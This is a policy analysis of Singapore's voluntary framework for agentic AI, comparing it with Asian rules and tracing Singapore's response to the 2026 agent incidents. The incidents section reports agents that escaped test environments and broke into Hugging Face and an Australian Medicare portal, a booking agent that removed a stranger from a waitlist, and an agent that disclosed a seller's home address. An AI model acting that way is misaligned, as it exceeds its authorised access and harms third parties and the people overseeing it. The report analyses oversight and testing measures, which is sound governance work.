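The duty to give notice is similarly unclear. Providers must inform users, but an applicant whom the agent silently scores may not count as a user. Rhim says only that the rules "may create expectations" that applicants will be told about AI that influences the decision. So a binding law can leave out the same people as IMDA's voluntary framework.

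The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A Singapore vendor that sold the agent to Korean employers would have to meet the high-impact duties if the agent were classed as high-impact. It would also need a representative in Korea if it had worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $681 million), Korean sales of at least 10 billion won or a million daily users in the country.

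#### Small fines and a long grace period

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is far below the EU's maximum and would hardly trouble a large vendor. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a representative, breaching a corrective order and refusing an inspection among the grounds for a fine. For most companies, a corrective order would matter more than the fine, since it could require changes to a product.

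Enforcement has barely begun. The science ministry promised a grace period of at least a year and may extend it. During this time it will generally defer investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. A screening agent that systematically rejected women might conceivably meet that test, but a merely unreliable one almost certainly would not.

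For most of 2026, the immediate risk of a penalty was little higher for a Korean company that ignored its duties than for a Singapore company that ignored IMDA, though the Korean company knew the risk would grow. The ministry has also set up a help desk and published guidelines on topics such as which systems are high-impact and how to assess their effects.

#### Korean guidance on agents

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, is preparing specific advice on agents, but this has taken longer than planned. Digital Today reported that the commission intended to prepare standards for agents in June. In March, officials discussed how an agent's authority can expand unintentionally as it links services, a concern described in MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026).

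Kim Byung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, surveyed 15 organisations in Korea and abroad that develop or use agents. 최 (2026) reported the results in September in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야"*. People usually gave final approval for payments, transfers to outsiders, and changes to personal data or permissions. Some organisations had a separate system, rather than the model, decide what data an agent could open or send out.

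When asked where the rules were unclear, eight of the 15 organisations named each party's legal status and responsibility. Seven were unsure how much of a user's authority they could hand to an agent. Six raised the permitted uses of data that an agent generates or combines, and six raised how long to keep an agent's memory. Fifteen organisations are too few to represent an industry, but their answers show what companies still don't know how to do, which IMDA's published case studies mostly don't cover. IMDA has also not settled their main concern, how to share responsibility.

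Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the commission, said on 7 December that the guide would appear that month. It will explain how existing privacy law applies to agents and leave newer problems for later rules, according to *송경희 개보위원장 "AI 에이전트, 최소한의 개인정보에만 접근해야"* (안, 2026). Song stressed that an agent should open only the data it needs to carry out its instructions, and warned that opening more could amount to collecting data without consent. IMDA recommends the same restraint as good practice, but in Korea an employer whose screening agent opened old medical notes that it did not need could have broken the law.

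### Hong Kong's privacy guidance

On 16 March, Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) warned organisations and the public to understand the privacy risks of OpenClaw and similar agents before using them (PCPD, 2026). Its full guidance followed on 25 August. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data privacy* points out that the guidance is not law but indicates what the PCPD regards as compliant behaviour.

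PCPD (2026) makes nine recommendations and ties most of them to the binding principles of Hong Kong's privacy ordinance. Agents are not legal persons, so an organisation remains accountable for the personal data its agents handle. A human should keep final control over decisions that may significantly affect someone, especially over "high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions". IMDA calls for human checkpoints in very similar cases.

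PCPD took its definition of agentic AI, and the basis for its security checklist, from guidelines that a Chinese national standards committee published in July. The checklist is more practical than most of version 1.0 of IMDA's framework. It covers steps from choosing an agent to uninstalling it, including reviewing the agent's long-term memory by hand and removing unused skills. Much of it also applies to individuals.

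The advice on transparency is the most valuable part for job applicants. The ordinance requires organisations to tell people why they are collecting their data, even if those people never exchange a message with an agent. PCPD suggests mentioning the use of agentic AI in that notice. An employer that did so would inform all 2,000 applicants when they applied, which is cheaper and fairer than telling only those who later correspond with the agent.

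### The Asian rules side by side

| | Singapore | China | South Korea | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document and date | IMDA's framework, 22 January 2026, revised in May | Implementation Opinions, 8 May 2026 | AI Basic Act, in effect from 22 January 2026 | Guidance on agentic AI, 25 August 2026 |
| Addressee | Deployers | Mainly officials and the AI industry | Developers and companies that offer products or services using AI | Organisations and individuals whose agents handle personal data |
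| Legal force | Voluntary | Government policy, with binding measures left to other rules | Binding | Advice on how to comply with a binding privacy law |
| Agents named? | Yes | Yes | No, but a privacy guide on agents is due in December 2026 | Yes |
| Identity or registration | Each organisation records its own agents' identities | Registration platforms proposed, with a national standard for identity codes | No register of agents | Logs of each agent's actions, but no register |
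| Penalty | None | None in the guide | Up to 30 million won, generally deferred until at least January 2027 | None in the guidance, though the privacy law applies |

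## Whether other governments and international bodies have drawn on the framework

The clearest international use of IMDA's framework is in the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, whose companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) quotes it alongside the EU AI Act and Chinese guidance. But Singapore organised the project, and IMDA staff helped to run it. Most other possible signs of influence are similarities, which are hard to interpret because officials in many countries were reading the same security guides and company papers.

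### What would count as influence

Some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others. From strongest to weakest, they are:

- adoption, when another government issues the framework as its own guidance or builds rules on it
- citation, when an official text quotes the framework or names it as a source
- mapping, when two public bodies publish a table that matches their documents point by point, as IMDA and NIST did in 2023 for Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and NIST's AI risk framework
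- shared wording, when an unusual phrase or list reappears without credit
- similarity, when a document published after January 2026 gives the same advice in different words

Some government work on AI came too early for the framework to have influenced it. Lawmakers had passed the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act before the framework existed, and Britain's ICO published its report on agents two weeks before the launch. NIST announced its initiative on agents less than four weeks after the launch, so that work was probably already under way. China's guide and the joint guidance from CISA and its partners came out in May, late enough to have drawn on IMDA's text, but plenty of other material was also available.

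### The same sources

IMDA itself borrowed a good deal, including the distinction between action-space and autonomy from the World Economic Forum and the definition of agentic AI from the CSA's draft. Another government could therefore use both without having read IMDA's framework.

It would also be hard to tell whether a regulator had drawn on version 1.5, because some of its content had appeared elsewhere first. IMDA's warnings about miscoordination, conflict and collusion match three failures named in a 2025 report by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity. OpenAI had already argued that developers should put some actions entirely out of an agent's reach and require a person's approval for others. If a regulator in 2027 told companies to block their payroll agents from certain tools and have someone approve each bank transfer, it could have learned this from IMDA, OpenAI or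 any competent security engineer.

An unusual item shared with the framework would be better evidence of borrowing. Guidance on agents rarely mentions IMDA's concern that new staff will lose the chance to learn their trade, so a foreign document that mentioned it in similar terms would more plausibly have drawn it from the framework.

One close match in wording comes from Hong Kong, whose privacy commissioner called in August for human control over "high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions". These are the first three of IMDA's four occasions for a human checkpoint, in the same order. Coincidence seems unlikely, but the phrase may not have come directly from IMDA, since Bengio and colleagues had used a nearly identical list in July. Hong Kong may have borrowed the phrase from Singapore, but it took its definition of agentic AI and the basis of its security checklist from the mainland.

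### The Singapore Consensus

The Consensus came out of the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as people from the EU's AI Office, India's IT ministry, a Chinese state research academy and the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes.

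The main report sets out priorities for research. The companion report proposes ten principles for managing the risks of agents and, for each one, summarises what governments advise and what companies do. Bengio and colleagues cite IMDA's framework, or its advice on OpenClaw, under six of them:

- least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs
- traceable identity
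- multi-agent stability
- runtime assurance, or checking that an agent in use still behaves as it did when the company approved it
- interruptibility
- human oversight

On identity, they quote IMDA's view that companies need to track each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. They cite this alongside the EU AI Act's transparency rules, the NCCoE's concept paper and China's proposed register of agents. For a seventh principle, on testing before deployment, they cite GovTech's framework instead of IMDA's.

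Singapore is one of several prominent sources in the companion report. The EU AI Act also appears under seven principles, and Chinese documents appear under all ten. For their initial list of hazards, the contributors drew on a Chinese standards committee, the guidance from CISA and its partners, and OWASP, a community of software security specialists.

#### Who wrote it

IMDA provided one of the 14 steering committee members, two of the seven writing coordinators and four of the seven secretariat members. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Some of the attention to IMDA's framework may therefore reflect the involvement of IMDA staff.

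The citations still have some value as evidence, because contributors and outside reviewers commented on several drafts, and experts from competing companies and governments accepted a text that treats IMDA's advice as a serious reference. But they took part as experts, and their participation did not amount to their governments endorsing the framework. Bengio and colleagues call the Consensus "not a policy document" and describe the companion report's findings as exploratory.

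The companion report also serves as an informal mapping. One of its aims is to find areas of agreement that might support "interoperability, mutual recognition, and global compliance". It shows that IMDA's checkpoints and Article 14 of the EU AI Act both concern human oversight. A company cannot conclude from this that meeting one will satisfy the other, because that would require an agreement between the authorities.

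#### Where the Consensus goes further

Bengio and colleagues ask more of developers than IMDA does. Under their principle on identity, developers should signal any major change to a model so that deployers know to recheck their agents. IMDA tells deployers to review an agent when its model changes but gives them no way to find out about the change. A government that later adopted the duty to signal changes would have improved on IMDA's advice, even if its officials had first read about the problem in the framework.

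The Consensus also does more for people who are affected by an agent but never interact with it, such as the job applicant it scores. Its principle of "legibility" calls for explanations that these people can understand. Here it follows the EU AI Act, citing the right to an explanation in Article 86.

In one citation, the Consensus says that IMDA is "mandating" checks after deployment, although IMDA only recommends them. Law firms and at least one academic paper had already made the same kind of mistake. A reader abroad who knew the framework only through the Consensus could easily conclude that Singapore had introduced binding rules for agents.

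### International organisations, standards and joint testing

In September 2026, a working group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) announced in *Governing with agentic AI* that it would study how governments should use agentic AI (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026). The work builds on an OECD paper from February and uses that paper's definition, under which agentic AI generally consists of several coordinated agents working over extended periods. The OECD did not copy this definition from IMDA, whose own definition also covers a single agent. An employer with one screening agent would fall within IMDA's definition but might not fall within the OECD's.

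The OECD also collects reports from companies under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme that began during Japan's presidency of the G7. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 reporting organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight said they assess the whole system, including the agent's tools, memory and connections, as well as the model. IMDA recommends much the same assessment, but the companies' descriptions of their practices do not show whose advice they followed.

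IMDA drew on the World Economic Forum's 2025 report, but no influence in the other direction is documented. Launching the framework at Davos gave IMDA an international audience, but the Forum did not endorse the framework by hosting the launch.

#### Standards

A citation in a technical standard would probably matter more than one in a research report, because buyers can write standards into contracts and auditors can check products against them. Bengio and colleagues rely on standards from 2022 and 2023 for the stages of an AI system's life, so IMDA's framework could not have shaped those standards. They also used the CSA's guidelines on securing AI, so Singapore did have some influence, but through a different agency and an older document.

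IMDA may have more success with a technical project. According to AsiaOne, IMDA is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to explore whether the Domain Name System could identify and verify agents on different platforms. The system turns web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other. If the idea worked and became a common standard, companies abroad might use technology IMDA had helped develop without reading its framework.

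In the same speech to Parliament in November, Lau said that China, the United States and Estonia were also exploring trusted identities for agents, but did not claim that other countries were following Singapore in this work.

#### Joint testing

National AI safety institutes, including those of Singapore and Britain, tested agents together in 2025, before the framework was published, so that work could not have drawn on it. Their experience may have helped IMDA write the framework's advice on testing.

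Testing software can spread more easily than governance advice because an institute can run it without accepting anyone's policy. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, one AI agent constructs realistic situations and observes how another behaves in them. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI used Petri in a joint exercise and how Britain's AI Security Institute used it in its own tests. Singapore's starter kit for testing agents, released in October, might therefore reach more countries than the framework, especially if it helps testers find faults that their own tools miss.

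### Interest from practitioners abroad

Australian interest in the framework falls short of adoption. egovau's *Singapore’s agentic AI framework gives government a practical path forward* (2026), a post on a digital government blog, recommended version 1.5 to Australian public agencies the day after its release. Most federal agencies there already have to name accountable officials, keep internal registers of AI uses and carry out impact assessments. According to the post, IMDA's advice would add practical detail about tools, permissions and monitoring.

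The same post criticises the framework from a government buyer's point of view. It argues that agencies should define and measure an agent's public benefit, such as a shorter backlog, and that IMDA's procurement advice is too thin. It says contracts should, for example, give an agency control over model changes and let it disable particular functions quickly. It also proposes that agencies share logging formats and contract clauses so that small offices do not have to write their own. These suggestions are useful, but a blog cannot commit the Australian government. If the government wrote IMDA's distinction between action-space and autonomy into its own AI policy, that would be much stronger evidence that Australia had drawn on the framework.

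Headlines can also exaggerate the framework's reach. FutureCIO's *ASEAN leaders convene to operationalise Singapore’s new Model AI Governance Framework* covers a roadshow in Singapore with speakers from Microsoft and the security company Armor. The event had no connection to the governments of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), though the headline makes it sound like a regional summit.

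### ASEAN

Other ASEAN governments are the most likely group to adopt the framework, because they have followed Singapore's lead on AI before. IMDA led the writing of ASEAN's first AI guide, which the bloc launched at a meeting in Singapore in February 2024. The guide arranges its advice for organisations under the same four headings as Singapore's 2020 edition, including one on the level of human involvement in decisions. ASEAN (2024) also recommended a working group on AI governance. The group began work in March 2024 with IMDA as its chair and later wrote a supplement on generative AI, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*.

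| Subject | Singapore's framework | ASEAN's guidance | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional AI | January 2019, second edition January 2020 | February 2024 | About four years after the second edition |
| Generative AI | 2024 | January 2025 | About a year or less |
| Agentic AI | January 2026 | No published guide; Singapore plans work on standards and testing tools in 2027 | Not yet known |

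In a June 2026 keynote address at the Asia Economic Summit, Minister Josephine Teo said that ASEAN had "adopted broadly the same approach" as Singapore. She was speaking of AI governance in general, and her remark is a fair description of the 2024 guide. It does not mean that ASEAN has adopted the framework's advice on agents.

Other governments now cite ASEAN's guides. The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026) formally recognised both. Singapore's early ideas have thus reached an official text with Japan, but under ASEAN's name. If the same happened with Singapore's ideas about agents, anyone looking only for citations of IMDA would underestimate IMDA's influence.

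ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026, six days before IMDA launched its framework. Their joint statement (ASEAN, 2026) referred to the two existing guides and a planned AI Safety Network but did not mention agents. The ministers also adopted a declaration that has the working group lead efforts to harmonise AI policy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration (6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting) including Artificial Intelligence commitments*. IMDA chairs that group, which would therefore be the most natural body to write a regional guide to agents.

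ASEAN's chair cannot impose its own text on the members, which differ greatly in wealth and technical skill. ASEAN also plans to cooperate on AI with China, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU, each of which has its own ideas about governing it. In Hanoi the ministers noted a project whose recommendations, drawn from a dialogue with industry, let each country choose the actions that suit it. IMDA's voluntary advice would fit this approach well, but a ministry could adopt the easy parts, such as telling customers that they are dealing with an agent, and leave out the costly testing.

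Cepeda (2026) reported in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that members signed common rules on digital trade, data flows and AI on 14 November. The agreement should take effect in early 2027, although countries will implement it at different speeds. It gives the region another place to discuss agents, but common rules on AI could be written without drawing on IMDA's work.

Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. AsiaOne reported that Singapore's government intends to promote international standards and common testing tools for agentic AI. These plans concern testing more than the framework's other three dimensions, and countries could adopt a regional test kit without adopting IMDA's advice on who should approve an agent's actions. ASEAN's digital ministers next meet in Brunei in January 2027. ASEAN released both earlier guides around this annual meeting, so a guide to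 agents could appear there, though it took four years to turn Singapore's 2020 edition into regional guidance.

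## The agent incidents of 2026 and Singapore's response

Between July and September 2026, four of the largest AI developers disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. IMDA had published its framework about six months before the first disclosure. Most of the break-ins happened while developers were testing their own models, but IMDA wrote the framework for companies that deploy agents. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what the framework leaves out than of whether its advice works.

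### What happened

OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. The agents were working on a benchmark of their maximum ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. According to *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026), OpenAI had not intended the attack, and Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported that their own agents had hacked other organisations.

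Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but they were connected to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. On 19 June it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive" but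 objected that nobody had asked the agent to break in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

The delay in reporting the breach angered the government at least as much. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not notice the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, so the government caused some of the delay itself.

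### Australia's response

A bipartisan parliamentary committee on AI began work in August, before the public knew about the Medicare breach. OpenAI conceded to the committee in October that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. He also said new monitoring allowed staff to stop training if a model accessed the internet in a way it was not supposed to.

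The committee sent its early advice to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

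The Australian government ran a separate "rapid review" and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reported that Australia would create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. But the recommendation on reporting was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted by Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents, in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review created no reporting duty and set no start date.

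The review also raised the possibility of a "failure to prevent" offence. Laws of this type usually punish a company for not taking reasonable precautions, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to break in. That would suit agent incidents well, because the people involved often do not intend what the agent does. But the government published only the review's recommendations, not its findings, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the remedies fit what went wrong.

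The parliamentary committee's final report followed in late November and made more than 40 recommendations, including a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. At the beginning of December, Australia had firmer plans than Singapore for regulating developers but had not yet made them law.

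### Would IMDA's framework have applied?

On 14 October Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, cited the Australian breach and two smaller incidents. In one, an agent booking a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. In the other, Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes both smaller incidents.

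A week earlier, a Singapore minister had mentioned a local case. An employee of the food chain Bee Cheng Hiang used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed the addresses of more than 95,000 customers, AsiaOne reported.

| Incident | Setting | Does the framework cover it? | Most relevant advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by agents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google | Developers' tests | Barely | Run dangerous work in a closed environment and have a way to stop the agent |
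| Medicare portal | A research task inside OpenAI | Partly | Limit outside access and set alerts for unusual behaviour |
| Gym waitlist | A personal errand | Yes, if an organisation supplied the agent | Restrict the tools and test the whole workflow |
| Marketplace address | A consumer product | Yes, with Meta as deployer | Require approval before the agent sends personal data |
| Bee Cheng Hiang emails | An employee using an AI-written script | Only by analogy, since the script may not have been an agent | Train staff and check before sending messages |

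#### Developers' tests

IMDA's technical advice on isolation would have been sensible for the laboratories too. But its advice on limiting tools would not suit a company measuring the most a model can do in a cyberattack, because the model needs its hacking tools for the test. The safety of such a test therefore depends almost entirely on how well the model is isolated.

IMDA treats testing mainly as a safeguard and recommends that the test environment resemble real use as closely as is safe. The break-ins show that tests can also do damage. A deployer that tests a purchasing agent on a copy of its live system should first make sure that the copy cannot place real orders.

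The framework also offers little to organisations affected by other companies' agents. Hugging Face had not deployed OpenAI's agents and could not set their permissions. It needed strong defences and prompt notice from OpenAI, which are matters for security guidance and incident reporting.

#### The Medicare breach

The Medicare case is more relevant to IMDA's intended audience, because a consultancy could easily ask an agent to research health spending. IMDA would advise that consultancy to restrict the agent's access to outside systems and to set alerts for events such as attempts to open forbidden files. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. An alert at that point might have brought in a person before the agent moved on to the portal.

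A checkpoint based only on IMDA's examples of irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions, would probably have missed the break-in, since reading a statistics portal looks harmless. The deployer would have needed to catch the unusual behaviour instead. If the agent still got through, the framework contained no instruction for the deployer to inform Services Australia.

#### The consumer cases

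The Marketplace case fits the framework best. Meta built the agent and offered it to the public, a home address is personal data, and nobody can unsend a message that contains one. Under IMDA's advice, these are good reasons for a human checkpoint. Asking the seller first would probably have prevented the visit.

The gym booking is a more awkward case for the framework. IMDA uses scheduling as its example of an easily reversible action, so a supplier following the risk table could reasonably have rated the agent low-risk and let it work without approval. Yet the agent harmed a stranger who was waiting for the same class. A narrower tool would have protected that person better than a checkpoint, because an agent that could only add or cancel its own user's place could not have changed anyone else's. Version 1.5 favours this kind of limit, which the surrounding system enforces.

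None of these accounts identifies an organisation that had followed IMDA's advice, so they cannot show that the advice failed. The advice fits the Marketplace case well, but it might not have worked there, because Meta could have read the framework and still decided against a checkpoint.

### What Singapore's ministers said

The government's first reaction was muted. On 21 July Josephine Teo said the safety issues raised by agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). On 5 August Lee Hui Ying, a member of Parliament, asked how the government was assessing the risks after reports that OpenAI's models had carried out cyberattacks autonomously. MDDI referred Lee to an answer from 5 May, which predated OpenAI's disclosure (MDDI, 2026).

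Another member, Cai Yinzhou, asked on the same day whether the ministry would introduce mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses of agents. MDDI pointed to its July reply to Alex Yeo, the nearest thing to a public test for new rules. In that reply, MDDI said the need for regulation depends on how people deploy a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm. If those measures fall short and officials can design a suitable response, the government promises to act in good time. The test is reasonable but has no threshold that a company or a court could apply.

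The Medicare breach changed the tone. On 2 October Teo wrote on social media that "no single safeguard will be enough" and pointed to IMDA's framework for practical protections, including monitoring and human approval for high-risk tasks. Teo also warned that criminals can download openly available models and remove their safeguards (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*). A rule for OpenAI or Google would not affect those models, so organisations would need stronger defences even with such a rule.

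Teo added in written answers on 6 October that no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent. The lack of reports is only partly reassuring, because Services Australia did not know about its own breach until OpenAI wrote to it. Teo also said that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026).

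The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the risks of agents were "extensions of existing challenges", so existing guidelines and regulations applied, but the government was reviewing how to strengthen them for more autonomous systems. He asked private companies to take "appropriate care and responsibility", according to the Business Times article *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (Tan, 2026). Regulators were also working with operators of critical services, such as power or telecommunications, on safeguards that could be voluntary or mandatory.

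#### Telling governments when something goes wrong

Alex Yam, another member, asked whether AI developers have to notify Singapore promptly of an incident. Tan Kiat How did not mention any such requirement. He said that Singapore "certainly welcomes" developers taking responsibility, that organisations could not wait for others to tell them about a hack, and that the government would keep reviewing its rules on incident reporting.

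Singapore's existing reporting rules apply mainly to the organisation whose systems or data are affected. The Personal Data Protection Act, for instance, requires companies to report breaches that affect 500 or more people, which would cover a leak on the scale of Bee Cheng Hiang's. Such rules do not help when the victim hasn't noticed an intrusion and the only company that knows about it is abroad.

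Senior Minister K. Shanmugam tried to close this gap through talks with AI companies. During Singapore International Cyber Week in October, Singapore and other governments told companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that they wanted accurate information about incidents in real time. Officials from both China and the United States attended one of the meetings. Shanmugam said the companies had generally cooperated but called the talks "a work in progress", and he acknowledged that countries depend on these firms for technology.

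Real-time notice would have been a large improvement on 83 days. But OpenAI apparently had not yet found the Medicare breach in June, so it could not have reported it then. A useful duty would have to cover monitoring as well as notification, and each government would need a staffed contact point so that warnings did not sit in a public inbox.

### The testing kit and the first accredited testers

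IMDA released its Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability on 14 October, after consulting government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents. The kit sets out four steps. A company identifies the risks, designs tests, analyses the results and logs, and then keeps monitoring and retesting. It should check:

- which tools the agent used and what information it opened
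- which decisions it made on the way to its result
- whether it took any wrong or unauthorised action
- whether it stayed within its permissions
- whether the safeguards around it worked

The gym booking shows why the steps an agent takes matter as well as the outcome. A tester who checked only the outcome would see that the user had a place in the class and would pass the agent. The log would show that the agent had also changed another member's booking. But the test would reveal this only if the practice booking system had a similar weakness, and a tester who doesn't know about a weakness is unlikely to build it in.

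On the same day, Ng named the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's subsidiary, runs the programme and evaluates applicants' technical competence, operations and finances. Teo had announced the programme on 18 May, and the foundation aimed to build a supply of competent testers for areas from healthcare to hiring, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

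Accreditation lasts one year and covers specific competencies. According to AsiaOne, Ng warned that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of system. An employer with a job-screening agent should therefore ask whether a tester knows how to look for unfair scoring, since a firm that is skilled at tricking chatbots into giving forbidden answers may have no experience with that.

Four of the five firms, including Resaro, also appear in version 1.5's acknowledgements. They commented on official advice to test agents and can now sell tests with an official label. This overlap is not surprising in a small market, and AI testers are sensible people to consult. But customers would have more reason to trust the label if the foundation published how the firms performed in its evaluation.

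IMDA's third announcement was the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce, which has more than 20 people from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI. It is meant to help those industries respond to attacks that use AI, share intelligence about new techniques and publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027. The taskforce is more relevant to the Medicare breach than the testing kit is, because it deals with how organisations defend themselves against other people's agents.

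### The debate on who answers for agents

On 4 November Tin Pei Ling, a member of Parliament, proposed a national registry that anyone could use to verify an agent's identity and mandate. Tin argued that agents act on people's behalf and so need to be identifiable and accountable, according to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026).

Jasmin Lau supported the aim without promising the registry. The government will work with industry and emerging standards first, then assess whether it needs common infrastructure of this kind. Lau ended by saying that agents "can act for us, but they cannot answer for us", AsiaOne reported. This restates IMDA's position on human accountability but still does not settle how liability is divided between developer, vendor and deployer.

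GovTech is building an internal registry of the agents that public agencies use and the officers responsible for them. IMDA recommends that every deployer keep similar records.

A registry would have done little about the break-ins, because an agent that gets in through a security hole doesn't need to present credentials. A registry would be more useful in ordinary business between companies whose agents deal with each other.

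### The Monetary Authority's guidelines

Singapore has gone furthest towards firm expectations in financial regulation. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. In response, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asia's securities industry, supported the overall approach, welcomed the idea that controls should be proportionate to risk, and described the draft as turning broad principles into "practical supervisory expectations".

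MAS has since rolled out the guidelines. It plans to consult the financial sector again in 2027 on what further guidance the sector needs for agents, which suggests that MAS does not regard the general guidelines as its final guidance on agents.

A bank that departs from MAS guidelines does not commit an offence, but MAS can take the departure into account when it assesses how risky the bank is. In July MDDI said that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" and can inform later policy. A bank would still be wise to take the MAS guidelines more seriously than IMDA's framework, because its own supervisor wrote them and will ask about them.

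MAS is also working with banks and AI companies to build a system called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. According to AsiaOne, the system is meant to confirm an agent's identity and permissions before a transaction goes through, and to keep records that auditors can check. If a company authorised its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 and the agent tried to pay $200,000, a working system could refuse the payment. IMDA's advice, by contrast, depends on the company having set the limit correctly in its own software.

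### Which of these measures bind anyone?

| Measure | Who it concerns | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Deployers | No |
| Testing kit | Organisations that build or use agents | No |
| Accreditation of testers | Testing firms | Only on firms that want the label, and nobody has to hire them |
| Taskforce on AI-enabled threats | Telecommunications and media companies | No, it will publish guidelines and best practices |
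| Request for real-time notice | AI developers | No |
| MAS guidelines | Financial institutions | Not as law, but MAS can weigh compliance in its supervision |
| MAS runtime safeguards | Institutions that use the system | Not yet, as it is still in development |
| GovTech's registry | Public agencies | Still in development |
| Existing law, such as the Personal Data Protection Act | Any organisation it covers | Yes, whether or not an agent was involved |

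Most of the binding measures therefore predate the incidents, and the autumn's announcements included no AI statute. By early December the government had apparently not published the result of its review or named any high-risk uses that would face stricter rules.

### A foundation or an admission?

The framework arguably let Singapore respond quickly in the autumn. When the Medicare breach became public, IMDA already had advice on permissions, approvals and monitoring that ministers could recommend, and working relationships with many of the companies it needed to consult. IMDA released its testing kit, which builds directly on the framework, while Australia was still discussing which institutions to create.

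The dates weaken this account somewhat. In January, IMDA had promised guidelines on testing agents. Teo had announced the accreditation programme in May, and MAS had begun its consultation before IMDA published version 1.0. Much of what looked like a response in October would have appeared anyway. This reflects well on Singapore's planning but is weaker evidence that the framework made the government quicker in a crisis.

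The review can also be read as an admission that advice was not enough. In May, MDDI had named no event that would lead to enforceable standards. Five months later, after an incident in another country, ministers were reviewing the rules and studying stronger safeguards. Under the ministry's July test, new rules make sense only if existing measures fall short, so ministers were at least treating it as an open question whether existing measures were enough.

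However, no minister said the framework had failed, and a government can review its rules and keep them. The incidents abroad also gave the government little information about how deployers in Singapore behave. If the review leads to mandatory approval for certain high-risk actions, the second reading will look much stronger, especially if the new rules repeat measures that IMDA had only recommended.

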